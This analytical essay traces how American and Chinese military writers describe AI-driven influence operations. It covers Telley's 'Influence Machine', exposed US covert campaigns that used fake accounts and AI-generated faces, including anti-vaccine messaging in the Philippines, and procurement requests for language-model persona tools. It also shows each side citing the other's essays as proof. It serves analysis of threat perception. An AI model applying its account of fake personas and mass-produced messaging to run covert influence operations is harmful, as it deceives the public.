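The American essay most like Li Bicheng's papers is *The Influence Machine* (Telley, 2018), published in October 2018. Christopher Telley was an army major who specialised in information operations and was studying at the Naval Postgraduate School. He described a hypothetical system that would generate content by algorithm, choose the right message for each person, and spread messages in such volume that rebuttals could not keep up. He thought all its parts already existed and that Russia was furthest ahead in developing them.

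Telley argued that the Pentagon was preparing for the wrong threat. It was spending almost $7 billion a year on robotics and, by his account, practically nothing on automated influence. Because a drone swarm can reach a few miles while a meme can reach everyone online, he expected influence to grow exponentially and the usefulness of drones to grow only in proportion to their number. As a historical example, he cited Martin Luther, whose supporters printed four times as many German works as their opponents in 1523. He believed a hostile state could use automated influence in a crisis to delay a democracy's response until it was too late.

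He also wanted the United States to respond partly in kind. He proposed a single authority to coordinate American information operations, "sometimes unattributed and even provocative". He wanted the content to be truthful, and his examples were modest, such as software to sort soldiers' camera footage for publication and chatbots to answer reporters' questions about policy. In an August 2018 briefing for a Joint Staff programme, Telley had concluded more bluntly that "we need AI-driven influence solutions" that spread as virally as the enemy's.

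Telley's paper had no official standing. The Association of the United States Army, a private organization, published it with a notice that the opinions were the author's. Like Li, Telley described a system that nobody had built, complained that his own side was behind, and worked at a military school rather than in a unit that ran campaigns.

The most useful passage for a foreign forecaster is Telley's aside that American combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for each region of the world, had more than $500 million for online influence work. He described this work as heavily dependent on contractors, prone to naive mistakes and too focused on terrorism.

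### The campaigns that became public

In August 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a set of accounts that Twitter and Meta had recently removed. For almost five years, the accounts promoted Western interests in the Middle East and Central Asia and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Their operators posed as independent news outlets and local people, and gave some personas AI-generated faces. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military. The *Washington Post* reported in September that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine psychological operations.

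Most of the posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two accounts with the largest followings openly declared a connection to the US military. Chinese operators have had similar results with fake accounts.

In June 2024 Reuters reported on a US military campaign that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Its operators used fake accounts to discourage Filipinos from trusting Chinese medical supplies and the Sinovac vaccine, the first COVID-19 vaccine to reach the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The operators later told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine. A senior defence official confirmed to Reuters that the military had disparaged China's vaccine in the developing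 world.

Both campaigns took place before ChatGPT, so they cannot test a forecast about language models. The later evidence consists of purchase requests reported by the news site The Intercept. In 2023 it found that US Special Operations Command, which oversees the army's psychological operations units, wanted deepfake technology for influence operations. In 2024 it described a wish list that included tools for creating online personas that look like real individuals, with matching photographs, video and audio. A 2025 document included requests for groups of cooperating language models that could assess the online situation, write replies and increase the scale of influence operations. It also included a request for models of whole societies on which planners could test messages.

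The 2025 request closely resembles Li's 2020 design, including the rehearsal on a simulated audience. It is better evidence of intent than Li's papers because it came from an office with a mission and a budget. Like the PLA's requests for deepfake tools, it is not evidence that anyone delivered the system.

### How well the journals would have predicted them

The table below compares the two exposed campaigns with forecasts that a Chinese analyst could have drawn from Telley's paper at the end of 2019.

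| Forecast at the end of 2019 | Basis in Telley's paper | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| American commands run online influence campaigns through contractors | The aside on budgets | Correct |
| They will turn from terrorism towards Russia and China | His call to prepare for rivalry between great powers | Correct. Operators of both campaigns attacked China |
| Operators will sometimes hide who they are | "Sometimes unattributed" | Correct |
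| The content will be truthful | His recommendation | Wrong for the campaign against Chinese vaccines |
| AI will give such campaigns enormous reach | His central argument | Wrong for these campaigns. AI supplied some of the faces, and few people responded |

Three of the five forecasts were correct, but the analyst did not need a military journal to make them. In 2011 the *Guardian* reported that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had awarded a $2.76 million contract for software that would let each operator control up to ten false identities. Anyone who remembered that story would have expected fake American accounts. The paper's contributions were the sum of money it gave and the prediction that the commands would change targets. By 2018 other officers and the Pentagon's published strategy were also predicting that change.

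The error over truthfulness matters more, because it probably affects most Western writing of this kind. An American officer can publicly recommend more money, more speed and even anonymity, but he would find it hard to recommend lying to Filipinos about a vaccine, so Western journals probably understate deception. Li could write openly about "online information deception" in 2016, and a Chinese reader who expected American officers to be equally frank would conclude that they had no plans for deception.

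Telley, a US information operations officer, complained that the Pentagon was spending practically nothing on automated influence at a time when covert networks linked to the US military were already active. The complaint can still be true, because people ran most of those accounts. Such complaints, including Li's that online posting still relied on human labour, are decent evidence that a military lacks a particular technology but poor evidence that it has no covert campaign.

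The NATO essays would have misled her more than Telley's writing. The exposed campaigns were American, and nothing in the accounts by Reuters or by Graphika and Stanford suggests that NATO ran them. An analyst who treated "NATO" and "the United States" as interchangeable would have mistaken du Cluzel's demand for offensive capabilities for the plan behind the vaccine campaign. Western readers make the same mistake when they match a PLA article with a campaign by the Chinese police.

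NATO's own supporters doubt that it could carry out such a plan. According to Small Wars Journal, NATO still lacks most of the strategic communications capabilities its planners have requested, and member countries often give senior posts in the field to officers with no background in it.

### How the influence machine reached China

In July 2023 Zhang Guangsheng published an article on the national security risks of generative AI in *Frontiers* (人民论坛·学术前沿), an academic journal from a publisher under the Party's *People's Daily*. Zhang wrote that the US government was working on an "influence machine" (影响力机器). Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes the passage as an example of how much PLA researchers fear American AI.

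The definition is more distinctive than the phrase "digital influence machine." The phrase alone would prove little about its origin, since the American research institute Data & Society had used it in 2018 to describe the online advertising industry.

| | Telley, 2018 | Zhang, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First part | Algorithmic content generation | Algorithm-generated content |
| Second part | Personalised targeting | Personalised targeting |
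| Third part | "Firehose" dissemination | Intensive information dissemination |
| Status | Hypothetical | A project under way |
| Leading developer | Russia | The United States |
| Purpose | To stop a democracy from responding in a crisis | To subvert other countries from inside and discredit them from outside |

The three parts match in content and order, and a translator might well render the odd image of a firehose as "intensive". Zhang's phrase therefore almost certainly comes from Telley, though perhaps indirectly. NSI, a company that hosts material for the Joint Staff programme Telley addressed, had posted a summary of his talk online with the same three-part definition, and Zhang may also have found the definition in another Chinese article.

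Telley credits the firehose to a 2016 RAND paper by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, who called Russian propaganda a "firehose of falsehood". An American description of Russian methods thus became part of a major's thought experiment, and then part of a supposed American programme.

Zhang mistakenly presented one officer's recommendation as a government project, though the mistake was partly excusable because Telley did want American tools of this kind. RAND's researchers nearly made the same mistake with Li. Zhang could have found better evidence than Telley's paper, since The Intercept had published the request for deepfakes four months earlier.

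Zhang's article also accuses the United States of trying to use AI to "demonize" Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and cites this as an example of precise attacks on political leaders. Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces the accusation to China's Foreign Ministry. PLA authors call the general tactic "public opinion decapitation" (舆论斩首) and believe that Washington used it against the leaders of Iraq and Libya.

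### Who invented the cognitive domain

PLA researchers often credit the US military with the idea that the mind is a domain of war. They have a point about the vocabulary. *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, published by a Pentagon research programme in 2001, divided conflict into physical, information and cognitive domains, and PLA theorists use the same three. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga argues that their interest comes from the Party's older fear of losing control at home, which the Arab Spring sharpened. Both explanations can be true, because the PLA could have adopted American terms to describe a concern the Party already had.

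Western authors credit cognitive warfare to their adversaries. Du Cluzel wrote that adversaries had already integrated the new space of competition and had forced cognitive warfare on Western democracies. He also wrote that China had "defined" cognitive domain operations and "military brain science", as if the state had adopted both definitions. The definition of military brain science comes from a 2018 article by three military doctors in the *Chinese Journal of Traumatology*. The PLA's 2020 textbook left the cognitive domain off its list of new domains, and NATO does not recognise it either. Writers on each side therefore treated the other's doctrine as settled when neither side had settled doctrine.

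### Each side's texts as the other's proof

Krewson uses China the way Zhang uses America. She cites press reports on the leaked GoLaxy files and writes that the company's propaganda system "has been deployed" in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China, and that it went beyond Russian troll farms by mass-producing content with AI. But Doublethink Lab's researchers could confidently tie only four accounts to the company. From the GoLaxy case and other examples, Krewson concludes that NATO must invest in its own influence capabilities and put cognitive warfare into its doctrine, training and planning.

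PLA authors can then cite calls like hers. The steps of the cycle are simple:

1. An author on one side reads a proposal from the other and reports it as a programme.
2. The author uses the programme to argue for a response.
3. A reader on the other side reports that argument as a programme.

The number of texts that mention a threat can grow even if no one lies and no new system exists, so an analyst who counts them will think the evidence is growing. Zhang's article takes its description of an American influence machine from an American essay, so it adds no evidence that such a machine exists.

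Real operations also contribute to the cycle. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA authors often retell public reports of American influence operations, such as the *Washington Post*'s article on the Pentagon review, and use their fears of such operations to justify a Chinese response. The two researchers who called for the courage to use social bots, for example, proposed "information bombing" to drown out an enemy's social network.

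Each side also describes its own attacks as defence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes the Pentagon's view that Beijing regards any use of online narratives against the Party's system as offensive and its own operations in reply as defensive. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* similarly compares "persistent narrative offense" to NATO's fighter patrols over the Baltic states, which nobody in the alliance considers aggressive. One difference is that the campaign it proposes would be open and truthful, with deception only for military opponents. A Chinese reader who knows about the American operators who posed as Central Asian journalists has little reason to trust that promise.

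Some Chinese authors do not blame Washington alone. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), who teach at civilian universities in Beijing, argue that generative AI makes cognitive warfare more effective for every country that uses it, lastingly pollutes the information environment and raises the risk of conflict. Yang Nan (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, compares American and Russian information warfare and recommends that China both plan systematically to reduce the risks and hold the initiative in international public opinion. A foreign analyst could classify the second aim as either defensive or offensive.

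### Fear or advocacy

When PLA authors describe an American threat, some Western analysts suspect that they are recommending the same methods for China. A Chinese officer cannot easily propose a covert campaign against foreigners in a public magazine, but he can describe how well the Americans run one. The form of many articles supports this suspicion. In January 2023 Ban Wentao and Xie Mingxiu published an article in *Military Correspondent* on how Western countries apply AI to public opinion warfare. Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates part of the subtitle as "Research and Enlightenment". The word he renders as "Enlightenment", 启示, is closer to "lessons", and articles in this genre usually describe a foreign practice to support recommendations at the end.

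A June 2023 article by Chen Changxiao and three co-authors shows how the change of subject happens. Its title refers to "countermeasures" to ChatGPT, but they go on to explain that better deepfakes make offensive cognitive operations more covert and easier to "integrate" into daily life, and by that point it is unclear whose operations they mean.

But there is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. The Party worried about foreign information long before generative AI, and it has accepted drawbacks to guard against it. It blocks foreign websites that its own researchers could use, and since August 2023 it has required chatbots that serve the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", which is likely to make Chinese models worse. A government that had invented the threat to excuse its own campaigns would not need to burden its AI companies in this way. The threat was also partly real,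 since American operators had been running fake accounts that criticised China.

The motives behind the Western essays are easier to judge than those behind the Chinese ones. Telley and Krewson plainly believe in the danger they describe, and both want more resources for their own field. Both could make their recommendations openly, but each still began with the enemy, since that is the most persuasive way to ask for money. The best explanation of the Chinese passages is therefore that most of the writers believe what they write about America, and that some also want China to do what they say America is doing. The evidence does not require the further assumption that they are insincere and writing in code.

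An article's description of the enemy is weak evidence of what the PLA itself is building. Suppose, with invented numbers, an analyst gives a 30 per cent chance that the PLA is building AI personas. She expects to find articles about an American influence machine in 90 per cent of cases where it has such a programme and 85 per cent where it does not, because PLA authors fear America either way. Finding one raises her estimate only to about 31 per cent. An article whose author also requests bots for use on foreign platforms is rarer but stronger evidence. If she expects to find one in 30 per cent of cases with a programme and 10 per cent without, it raises her estimate from 30 to 56 per cent. She should therefore spend most of her time on an article's recommendations. Requests for detection software, censorship or public education fit a fear of American operations, while requests for accounts,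 foreign-language text and ways round a platform's checks fit a plan to run influence operations.

Whether Chinese fears are sincere or only a pretext also affects what the West should do. If they were a pretext, American restraint would change nothing. If they are sincere, every exposed American campaign and every essay calling for "narrative offense" strengthens the officers who want China to reply. Replacing fake accounts with open and truthful broadcasts would remove one grievance but not the main one, because Beijing also regards accurate foreign reporting as subversion when it weakens the Party.
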